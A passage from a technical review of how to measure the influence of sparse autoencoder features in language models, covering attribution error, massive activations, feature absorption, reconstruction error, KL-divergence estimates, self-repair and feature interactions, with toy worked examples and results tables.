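| Five-step Hessian correction of 256 neurons | 1.313% | 169.23 |
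| Integrated gradients for 256 neurons, eight steps | 1.313% | 147.10 |
| Exact sample, median shift and exact checks | 0.952% | 2.69 |
| Exact measurement of every neuron | 0% | 125.24 |

Correcting 256 neurons in five steps took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. The errors in the middle rows are not a fair test of the corrections' accuracy, because the other 14,080 neurons kept their original estimates.

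A second version estimates each component's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the component's average effect on new ones. For factual prompts, this lowered the error in the average effects of attention heads by 75–79%. But on the indirect-object task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues had measured heads mainly on prompts where their attributions were large, and the errors on those prompts were probably not typical. They project that, where the correction helped, it would need to be used on roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts to save as much computation as the initial measurements required.

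Zhang and colleagues did not test SAE features, and their method would need some changes to handle them. For an inactive feature, the zero-ablation estimate is already exact, so a shared correction would introduce an error. Learning from earlier prompts would also be harder, since most features are active on few of them.

The method is also poorly suited to finding saturated features. In the sigmoid example, the estimate is too low by 0.497, and a shift of 0.03 would barely change it. The exact checks would probably miss the feature too, because they are made on components with large attributions, and a sample of 64 out of 14,336 would include it less than 1% of the time. Using some of the exact measurements on features with high reliability scores might catch more saturated features, but neither paper tests this.

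## How does the autoencoder itself distort the estimate?

Removing a feature and rerunning the model avoids the errors of the first-order estimate, but the result still describes one feature of one trained SAE. The model normally runs without the SAE and may not use that feature as a unit. Many sets of features can reconstruct the same residual stream vector, and a feature's measured influence depends on which set the SAE learned.

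Suppose two features have decoder directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and both have an activation of 5. They contribute (3, 4) and (3, −4), which add up to (6, 0). Ablating the first feature leaves (3, −4). The original vector was 0 in its second dimension, so the −4 is a side effect of how the SAE divided the vector.

Suppose the output is x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the vector's two entries. Removing the first feature lowers the output from 6 to −5, so its influence is 11. Removing the second feature instead raises the output from 6 to 11, so its influence is −5. Another SAE could reconstruct the same vector from a single feature with direction (1, 0) and activation 6, whose influence would be 6. Attribution gives the same three values because this output is linear.

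When the output is curved, ablation can exaggerate the influence of both features at once. If the output is x₁ − x₂²/4, removing either feature lowers it from 6 to −1, so ablation assigns each an influence of 7. But removing both features lowers the output by only 6.

### Rebuilding one dominant direction

This kind of cancellation affects some of the features with the largest measured effects. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) traces it to massive activations, extremely large values that early feed-forward layers write into a few dimensions of the stream at a few tokens. These values attract attention to those tokens. They also dominate the variance, so that in the middle layers of the ten models tested, 70–99.9% of it lay along a single direction, called the main direction below.

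A TopK SAE limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are, so it doesn't favor one aligned feature over several that partly cancel. Delisle and Tan prove that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct a single direction perfectly. The total activation is smallest when every active feature points exactly along that direction. In the toy example, this total is 6 for the single feature and 10 for the pair.

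For each model, Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs with different random seeds and 64 active features per token. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. They counted a feature as having a match in another run if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one of that run's decoder directions. The last two columns of the table show the results of two remedies.

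| Model | Variance along main direction | All features with a match | Top 50 with a match | Top 50, aligned features excluded | Top 50, SAE trained without main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
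| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 87.0% | 96.0% | 93.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features with the largest ablation effects had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The problem was concentrated at the very top of the ranking, which is the part researchers usually study. Among the top 150 features, the share with a match was close to that of the whole dictionary. The two Gemma models, which had the least variance along the main direction, didn't have this problem.

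Most of the unmatched features pointed partly along the main direction. Each model had 38 to 106 of these partly aligned features, about 1% of the features in use, and at most 2.6% of them had a match in another run. On GPT-2's massive-activation tokens, about 63 of the 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with the main direction, compared with about 3 on ordinary tokens.

### Is the damage due to cancellation?

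To find out what caused the damage, Delisle and Tan split each top-50 feature's contribution into a part along the main direction and a part perpendicular to it. For the first feature in the toy example, these parts are (3, 0) and (0, 4). Removing only the perpendicular part leaves the main direction fully rebuilt, but it still reproduced 88–100% of the damage in GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, 78% in Pythia-6.9B, and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

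On its own, this result is weak evidence of cancellation, because an ordinary feature unrelated to the main direction would also score about 100%. The two Gemma models scored about 106%, although most of their top features were reproducible.

Removing the features together gives better evidence. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removing the right-angle parts of the top 50 features one at a time raised the loss by a total of 5.07, while removing them all at once raised it by only 1.98. Removing the parts along the main direction raised the loss by a total of 0.28 one at a time and by 4.43 all at once. This is what we would expect if the right-angle parts largely cancel each other out. Removing one feature unbalances them but barely weakens the main direction, while removing all the features takes away most of the imbalance and much of the main direction.

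Attribution rankings were also unstable. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by gradient times activation, 12.5% of the top 50 had a match in GPT-2 and none did in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma, where ablation had given reproducible rankings, only 45.5% had a match in the 2B model and 16% in the 9B model. One possible reason is that they summed the absolute values of the attributions over tokens. A feature that raises the loss at some tokens and lowers it at others then scores highly, even if ablating it barely changes the average loss.

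### Making the top features reproducible

The simplest remedy is to leave features aligned with the main direction out of the ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded those whose squared cosine similarity with it was at least 0.01, which removed 0.7–3.9% of the features in use. This threshold would exclude both features in the toy example, whose squared cosine similarity is 0.36. In GPT-2, the average ablation effect of the top 50 features fell from 0.097 to 0.013, so the excluded features had accounted for most of the apparent importance at the top of the ranking.

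A more thorough remedy is to subtract the part of the stream vector along the main direction, train the SAE on the rest, and add the subtracted part back before the later layers run. This also reduced the reconstruction error outside the main direction by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1–5% in the other models tested. However, it requires training a new SAE.

Penalizing the total size of the activations also helped. In GPT-2, adding this penalty to a TopK SAE raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction error. But features partly aligned with the main direction still made up 73% of the top 50, so the penalty mostly made these features' directions consistent between runs rather than removing the features. With slightly different training settings, the same penalty left almost no features active.

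Changing which tokens count can be enough to fix this problem in some models. When Delisle and Tan left the first token out of the ranking for GPT-2, the share with a match rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. Guo and colleagues' ablations already skipped the first token, so the problem probably affected them less. Skipping it doesn't help every model, because Qwen-2.5-7B has massive activations at other tokens too.

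Delisle and Tan chose five features from each top 50 and tried to make the model switch between "is" and "are" by copying in the features' activations from a prompt with a different subject. With the original rankings, this never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B, but with aligned features excluded, it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, it worked about 65% of the time with either ranking. A large ablation effect on general text therefore did not reliably predict which features could control this behavior, at least in the affected models.

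These SAEs were small and trained on only 5 million tokens, so the percentages may not apply to larger public SAEs. The problem also varies by layer. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the main direction accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 features had a match without any remedy.

### Unstable features, stable groups

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 and compared stable features, which recurred in at least 95% of runs, with unstable features, which recurred in at most 5%. The unstable features were active less than half as often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them to compensate. Removing them still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable features did.

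The two studies are compatible because they sampled features differently. Gerasimov and colleagues drew unstable features at random, so their samples would contain few of the features that rank highest in importance. Delisle and Tan also found that, across all features, the more important ones were slightly more reproducible, with rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.19.

Although the unstable features rarely recurred individually, Gerasimov and colleagues found that as a group they covered similar subspaces in every run. This suggests that each SAE divided the same part of the stream differently. In the toy example, the individual influences of the paired features differ from that of the single feature, but removing the pair has the same effect as removing the single feature. The influence of a group may therefore be more reproducible than that of its members.

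### One concept spread over several features

Even a feature that recurs in every run may not match a unit the model uses, because all the runs can share the same bias. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied two ways in which SAEs divide a concept among features. One is feature splitting, where a concept that has one feature in a small SAE has several in a larger one. For example, an SAE for Gemma-2-2B had separate features for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L".

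Splitting also divides the concept's influence between features. If starting with L adds 2 to some output, and three-quarters of the L words in a text are lowercase, the lowercase feature has an average influence of 1.5 over those words and the uppercase feature has 0.5. A researcher who finds only the uppercase feature would conclude that the concept matters much less than it does. This error is fairly easy to correct when the related features are easy to recognize.

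Absorption, seen earlier in the mathematics and algebra features, is harder to spot. Chanin and colleagues produced it in a toy SAE by making one concept appear only when another did. Suppose "short" and "starts with S" each add a vector of length 1 to the stream, at right angles to each other. Two separate features would need a total activation of 2 to rebuild the sum, while a single feature pointing halfway between them would need only 1.41. A penalty on activation size and a limit on the number of active features therefore both favor the single feature.

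They found the same pattern in an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 was active on most words starting with S, but not on "short", where feature 1085 was active instead. They used prompts that ask for a word's first letter and measured the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other letters. On "short", ablating feature 1085 changed this difference far more than ablating any other feature.

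Feature 1085's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a probe for words starting with S, about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity. But feature 1085's activation was about five times as large, so both features added a similar amount along the probe's direction. When Chanin and colleagues first removed that part of feature 1085's contribution, ablating the rest no longer had a notable effect. The model therefore relied on a minor component of this single-word feature to identify the word's first letter.

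Both features' influences were measured correctly on this prompt, but neither is the influence of the concept "starts with S". Feature 6510 has exactly zero influence on "short", although the concept matters there, and feature 1085's influence combines the concept's influence with that of whatever else the feature adds. Ablating feature 6510 to stop the model from using first letters would not work on "short" or any other absorbed word.

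Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token. Their measure probably misses many cases, because it counts only those where one feature has a much larger effect than any other and the usual features are completely inactive. It also doesn't work in late layers, where attention has already moved the spelling information to a later token.

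### SAE type and sparsity

Using more active features per token reduces absorption but can make features less precise. In autoencoders with few active features per token, the first-letter features that Chanin and colleagues studied were usually right when active but missed many words. In autoencoders with many, these features missed fewer words but were often active on the wrong ones.

The number of active features also affects how strongly the output responds to a decoder direction. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) compared SAEs on layer 6 of GPT-2 small. According to Lee's longer online write-up, Daniel (2024), they moved the stream vectors of about 2 million tokens by set distances along the directions of features that were inactive in that text, and measured the change in next-token probabilities. The distances went up to 101, while two real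 stream vectors are about 82 apart on average.

In all three types of SAE tested, features from SAEs with fewer active features per token changed the output more. According to the write-up, this may be simply because those features' directions are closer to the directions in which real stream vectors vary most, so it doesn't necessarily mean that those SAEs had found more important concepts.

The three types were an ordinary SAE and the two end-to-end versions from Braun and colleagues, described earlier. At about 30 active features per token, the features trained only to preserve the output had the *smallest* effect. Ordinary features had the largest, although the gap between them and the features also trained to match later layers shrank at longer distances. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance with the same number of active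 features.

Whether a feature's effect looks large also depends on the baseline. Every type of SAE feature changed the output more than a completely random direction did. But real residual stream vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, so Lee and Heimersheim also compared SAE features with differences between random vectors that had the same pattern of variation. SAE features had larger or smaller effects than these differences, depending on the type of SAE and its sparsity.

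Because the features were inactive, all of these results concern what the features could do if activated, not their influence on the text.

A later test found that SAE directions are special in at least one respect. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated stream vectors toward a chosen direction until a later layer changed by a set amount. They compared single directions with mixtures of two and summarized the result as an exponent p. If p is 2, the effect depends only on the overall size of the change. If p is above 2, a vector must be rotated further toward a mixture than toward a single direction to have the same effect.

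For directions built from pairs of contrasting prompts, p was about 2.3. By their formula, if the model is equally sensitive to both directions, an even mixture has to go about 5% further than either direction alone. For SAE directions, p was smaller but still above 2, and for random directions it was about 2. The SAE result comes from 33 frequently active features of one SAE, on layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B. It supports the idea that SAE directions have some special status in the model, but it doesn't replicate the 2024 comparison because it doesn't vary the type of SAE or its sparsity.

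The type of SAE also affects how reproducible the rankings are. In Delisle and Tan's comparison, SAEs with a ReLU encoder and a penalty on activation size had a match for 95–100% of their top 50 features in every model. TopK SAEs and two related designs did much worse in the models with a dominant direction. But the same penalty also encourages absorption.

### Influence in the reconstruction error

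The reconstruction error can also influence the output. When ablating a feature, a researcher can treat the error consistently by either keeping it in both the original and the edited run or dropping it from both. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the study of Claude 3 Sonnet mentioned earlier, keeps it. Xie and Al-Moubayed drop it and compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one.

The two methods agree if the output is linear, because the error adds the same amount to the output with and without the feature. Otherwise they can differ. In the first section's toy autoencoder, x was (3.4, 3.7), its reconstruction was (3, 4), and only one feature was active. Suppose a later neuron outputs the amount by which the second entry exceeds 3.5, or zero if it doesn't. Removing the feature lowers the neuron's output from 0.2 to 0 if the error is kept, and from 0.5 to 0 if the error is dropped.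 The feature's influence is 0.2 in the original model and 0.5 in a model that runs on the SAE's reconstruction.

Keeping the error gives a feature's influence in the model as it normally runs, but some of a concept's influence may be in the error, where no feature gets credit for it. Marks and colleagues score the errors alongside the features. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, they found that fewer than 100 features and errors combined accounted for most of the model's performance. When they removed the errors for the residual stream, performance dropped severely and stayed limited no matter how many features they included. Removing the errors for attention and feed-forward outputs did less harm.

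An important error node shows that something outside the features matters, but not what it is. The features can still be important. Marks and colleagues eliminated the model's performance on the task by ablating only a few feature nodes, with all the errors left in place.

A good reconstruction score doesn't guarantee that the error is harmless. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but only 0.11% of the variance lies outside the main direction, and the SAEs left 33% of that portion unexplained.

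Better reconstruction also doesn't ensure that the effects of individual features combine well. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at the same point in Gemma-3 1B on three tasks. Reconstruction error barely correlated with mistakes in predicting the sign of features' joint effects (−0.11 to −0.01). A direct measure of how poorly the features' separate effects combined correlated more strongly with those mistakes (0.27 to 0.43).

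The error can also change when a researcher traces a feature's effect through a second SAE in the next layer. Suppose the second SAE allows only one active feature at a time, and two features at right angles have encoder values of 5.0 and 4.9. An edit that lowers the first value to 4.8 makes the SAE switch to the second feature. The edit moves the stream vector by only 0.2 but the reconstruction by 7.0, so the error changes by nearly as much in the opposite direction.

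Ablating one feature often switches others on or off in the next layer. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, zero-ablated single features in five pairs of public TopK SAEs on neighboring layers, and the set of active features in the next layer changed in 74–89% of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for 73–84% of the squared change in activations, on average. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, where activations rise gradually from zero, they accounted for only 5%.

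Attribution usually assumes that the same features stay active. In one pair of SAEs on Pythia-70M, predictions made this way had a median error of 74% of the true change in the next layer's activations. Li reduced this to 12% by recalculating which features were active from the predicted encoder values. But when Li put the predicted activations back into the model, the corrected ones were worse than the uncorrected ones at predicting how the model's preference for the right verb form would change. The features that switched on or off implied a larger change in the residual stream than the model actually made.

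## How much does a feature's effect vary with context and measure?

A feature's effect can vary so much between prompts that a single score misrepresents it. If a feature raises the logit of the correct answer by 2 on one prompt and lowers it by 2 on another, its average effect is zero, the same as that of a feature that does nothing. The best estimation method also depends on which effect is being estimated, because a method that accurately predicts the change in one answer can predict other changes in the output poorly.

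The table shows four invented features and their influence on the correct answer's logit on four prompts.

| Feature | Influence on each prompt | Signed average | Average of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | +2, −2, +2, −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Steady | +2, +2, +2, +2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rare | +8, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 2 |

The signed average shows how much removing the feature from every prompt would lower the average output. It is the right summary for questions like "how much does this feature change the model's average loss?", but it can't distinguish the mixed feature from the inert one. Averaging absolute values separates those two but discards the sign, so the mixed feature looks the same as the steady one. It also keeps errors from canceling. If the attributions of a feature with no effect are off by +0.1 or −0.1 at random, their signed average is close to zero,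 but the average of their absolute values is 0.1.

The steady feature and the rare one have the same value on both averages. Only the full distribution of effects shows that the first acts on every prompt and the second on a quarter of them. The effects of real features also vary by prompt. In Guo and colleagues' language task, for example, the 23rd-ranked feature had a much larger effect on the prompt about Turkey than on those about Lebanon and Italy.

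### Comparing the change in every logit

Even the full distribution of effects on one logit leaves out what happens to every other token. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, therefore compared the changes in all logits when they removed the same feature from different prompts. Their method has four steps:

1. Take a prompt on which the feature is active and run the later layers on the SAE's reconstruction.
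2. Set the feature to zero at the token where the model makes its prediction, and run the later layers again.
3. Subtract the first set of logits from the second, which gives a vector with one entry per token in the vocabulary.
4. Repeat this for up to 64 prompts and scale every vector to length one.

The average cosine similarity between pairs of these vectors measures how consistent the feature's effect is. In a vocabulary of two tokens, for example, logit changes of (−2, 0) and (−4, 0) have a similarity of 1, because they differ only in size. Changes of (−2, 0) and (2, 0) have a similarity of −1, and changes of (−2, 0) and (0, −2) have a similarity of 0. For a feature to count as having one consistent direction, the average had to be at least 0.8.

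Hoang and colleagues used a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE, and a Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size. Each had about 65,000 features and was trained on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

The study examined two kinds of features. A "value-like" feature represents fixed information, such as facts about Paris. To find candidates, the researchers learned which features to swap between prompts so that the model would, for example, place Paris in Japan without changing the city's other attributes. A "pointer-like" feature supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word. To find these, they looked for features active on at least 90% of a task's examples, and nearly as consistently across different versions of the task. The four tasks were copying from a repeated random sequence, labeling groups of words, applying rules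 about made-up words, and translating single words. Translation also depends on stored knowledge, so they describe it as a hybrid but count its features as pointer-like.

| Effect across prompts | Pointer-like, all SAEs | Value-like, ReLU | Value-like, TopK | Value-like, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features analyzed | 239 | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One consistent direction | 3 (1.3%) | 5 (0.1%) | 14 (1.2%) | 6 (0.3%) |
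| A few directions, or nearly so | 1.3% | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |
| Diffuse or unresolved | 31% | 24% | 24% | 26% |
| No category fits | 67% | 62% | 38% | 43% |

The pointer-like total counts a feature once for each task it was selected for. The value-like totals include only features with measurable effects on at least eight prompts.

Few features of either kind changed the logits in a consistent direction. Value-like features were more likely than pointer-like features to have effects confined to a few directions, but no more likely to have a single consistent direction. Only 14 of the 10,632 value-like features showed a pure sign flip, moving the logits back and forth along a single line. So when a feature adds 2 to a token's logit on one prompt and subtracts 2 on another, its effects on other tokens usually don't simply reverse.

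These percentages depend on strict cutoffs that the researchers chose. A feature with an average similarity of 0.7 would fail the test, although its effects would be fairly similar from prompt to prompt. The largest group of features in every column fits no category, but that isn't evidence that their effects are scattered. The study also covers only one layer of one model, and only features selected using its tasks.

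### A changing direction can still be a consistent contribution

The effects of pointer-like features should vary with the prompt. If a feature helps the model copy a word, it should raise the logit of "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. Suppose removing it changes the logits of these two words by (−2, 0) on the first prompt and (0, −2) on the second. The similarity between these changes is zero, so the feature's effect has no consistent direction. But the feature's influence on the logit of the correct answer is +2 on both prompts.

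Hoang and colleagues also showed that sets of pointer-like features can have a large effect on accuracy. They removed each task's selected features together at the last token, this time keeping the reconstruction error in place. Removing nine TopK features reduced accuracy on the word-labeling task from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activations left it at 93.6% on average. Across all tasks and SAEs, removing the selected features lowered accuracy by 4 to 82 percentage points, always more than removing the comparison features did.

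A feature can therefore matter for a task without being useful for steering in a fixed direction. Adding the same multiple of its decoder direction may affect the output very differently from one prompt to another.

### Measuring the change in the whole distribution

Comparing raw logits gives every token equal weight, although most tokens have almost no chance of coming next. It also counts a shift that adds the same amount to every logit, which doesn't change any probabilities. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids both problems. If p is the original set of next-token probabilities and q is the set after an edit, then

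KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p_a log(p_a / q_a)

with the sum running over all tokens a. It is zero when the two sets are identical and positive otherwise.

Removing the first section's invented feature, which promotes both names, lowers the probability of "Mary" from 66.5% to 57.6% and of "John" from 24.5% to 21.2%, and raises that of "the" from 9.0% to 21.2%. The KL divergence is 0.054, even though the feature's influence on the logit difference is zero.

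Attribution can't estimate a feature's effect on KL divergence because it multiplies the feature's activation by the slope of the divergence before the edit. The divergence is zero at that point, which is its lowest possible value, so the slope is also zero and every feature gets an estimate of zero. The first useful term in the Taylor expansion is the second-order one, which comes from Fisher information.

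Fisher information measures how quickly a probability distribution changes as something it depends on changes. Here, that something is the model's position along a feature's decoder direction. If s_a is the slope of token a's logit along d_i, and s̄ is the average slope weighted by probability, then

Fisher information along d_i = Σ p_a (s_a − s̄)²

This is the variance of the slopes, with likely tokens counting more. If all logits rise at the same rate, it is zero. The Fisher information for all directions fits in one matrix G, and the value along d_i is d_iᵀGd_i. For a small edit,

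KL divergence ≈ ½ z_i² (d_iᵀGd_i)

Suppose the feature in the example has an activation of 1 and slopes of 1, 1 and 0 on the three tokens. The weighted variance is 0.082, so the estimate is 0.041. The true value is 0.054, so curvature causes errors here too.

### The best estimate depends on the effect

In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) tested this estimate on a TopK SAE with 32 active features per token, trained on layer 12 of Pythia-410M. Picozzi selected 71 features using one group of prompts and ablated the 57 that were active on a second group, for 303 ablations.

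The tests also covered a chosen objective, built from tokens that Picozzi picked for each feature using the first group of prompts. A third estimate, a selectivity ratio, compares a feature's effect on this objective with its effect on the distribution as a whole:

selectivity ratio = (attribution)² / (z_i² d_iᵀGd_i)

Suppose one feature has an attribution of 2 and a denominator of 4, and another has an attribution of 0.5 and a denominator of 0.05. Their ratios of squared attribution to denominator are 1 and 5. The second feature has the higher ratio because, although it affects the objective less, it changes the rest of the output much less.

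| Effect to predict | Better estimate | Rank correlation | Other estimate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Fisher estimate | 0.997 | Activation | 0.896 |
| Absolute change in the objective | Attribution | 0.987 | Selectivity ratio | 0.525 |
| Share of the probability change on the chosen tokens | Selectivity ratio | 0.935 | Attribution | 0.506 |

Attribution is suited to measuring how much a feature matters for a particular answer. The Fisher estimate is better for finding features whose removal would change the model's predictions most, whichever tokens are affected. The selectivity ratio helps with changing one behavior while disturbing others as little as possible. It is a poor guide to the size of an effect because the squared activation cancels out of its numerator and denominator.

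Activation did much better here than in the GradSAE test, where removing the most active features had relatively little effect on accuracy. The two results are compatible because subtracting a large vector from the residual stream usually changes the probability of some tokens, which raises the KL divergence, but those tokens may not include the answer to a particular question.

The correlations compare rankings, so an estimate could score 0.997 and still be consistently too high or too low. The test also covers only 57 features from one layer of a fairly small model. The Fisher estimate may not save any computation, because finding the slopes of all the logits along a feature's direction takes about one pass through the later layers, the same as removing the feature and measuring the KL divergence exactly. Picozzi describes an approximation that takes one backward pass for each of the most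 likely tokens. A researcher could reuse those passes for every feature, but this would save computation only if there were more features than tokens.

### When later layers compensate

A feature's total effect can be much smaller than its direct contribution to a logit because later layers respond to its removal. Earlier studies measured this for larger parts of models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer contributed to the logit of the model's top answer.

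"The Hydra Effect" reports that when an attention layer was disrupted, a later attention layer often increased its contribution. Some late feed-forward layers that normally lower the top answer's logit also lowered it less. For attention layers in the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, a layer with a direct effect of 3 would have a total effect of only about 0.9.

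Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the model makes up the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes disrupting the head raised the correct token's logit because later parts of the model overcompensated.

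Part of the compensation came from the final normalization. Disrupting a head usually shortened the final stream vector, so normalization amplified what remained. If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 10, removing it would lower the logit to 9.5 if the normalization scale stayed fixed. If the scale falls enough to amplify the rest by 2%, the logit is 9.69, so it drops by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They warn that this may be a side effect of putting the model in an unusual state, rather than a backup mechanism it learned.

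McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show the Hydra effect. The normalization effect should apply to features too, because it depends only on how an edit changes the vector's length.

Attribution includes some kinds of compensation but not others. If a later layer always subtracts 70% of what a feature adds, the gradient includes that response, and attribution correctly gives 30% of the direct effect. It misses a backup that starts working only after the feature has become much weaker. For example, suppose the output is

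z + the larger of 0 and 1.5 − z

where z is the feature's activation, currently 2. The second term is the backup, and it is inactive at z = 2. The slope is 1, so the attribution is 2. Removing the feature lowers the first term from 2 to 0 but raises the backup from 0 to 1.5, so the influence is only 0.5. Saturation makes attribution too small, but a backup like this makes it too large.

A small total effect therefore doesn't show that a component contributed nothing. In the original run, the feature supplied the full 2 units and the backup supplied none.

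### Why single effects don't add up

Removing two features together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of removing each one alone. The second-order expansion used earlier to correct a single feature's attribution also explains this. For two features at the same layer and token, the edit is −z_i d_i − z_j d_j. Substituting this into the expansion gives

joint influence ≈ influence of i + influence of j − z_i z_j (d_iᵀHd_j)

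where H is the Hessian of the chosen output. The last part is the cross term, which measures how much removing one feature changes the output's slope along the other. The table shows three invented outputs for two features that both have an activation of 2.

| Output | Influence of each feature alone | Cross term | Joint influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₂ | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| z₁ × z₂ | 4 | 4 | 4 |
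| z₁ + z₂ − ½ z₁z₂ | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The second row is the product from the earlier discussion of integrated gradients. Removing either feature lowers the output as much as removing both, so adding the single effects would count the same drop twice. In the third row, either feature is enough by itself. Removing one has no effect because the other compensates, but removing both lowers the output by 2. A researcher who ablates one feature at a time would conclude that neither matters.

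Attributions can't reveal these interactions because a first-order estimate of a joint effect is always the sum of the individual estimates. In the last two rows, the attributions are 4 and 0 per feature, so the estimated joint effects are 8 and 0, while the actual joint effects are 4 and 2.

The choice of measure also determines whether effects add up. Even if every logit is a linear function of the residual stream, KL divergence has a cross term:

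joint KL ≈ KL for i + KL for j + z_i z_j (d_iᵀGd_j)

Suppose removing either of two features alone causes a small KL divergence of 0.05. If both removals change the logits in the same way, removing both features doubles the change and roughly quadruples the divergence, to 0.20. If their effects are exactly opposite, the joint divergence is zero. The joint divergence is about 0.10, the sum of the two, only when the cross term is zero.

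With more features, every pair adds a cross term, and larger edits add interactions among three or more features. A set of 50 features has 1,225 pairs, so small interactions can add up to a large error. In Delisle and Tan's test on Qwen-2.5-7B, the separate effects of the top 50 features' orthogonal parts added up to more than twice their joint effect. Ablating the group together measures its joint effect in one additional run, but doesn't show how to divide that effect among the features.
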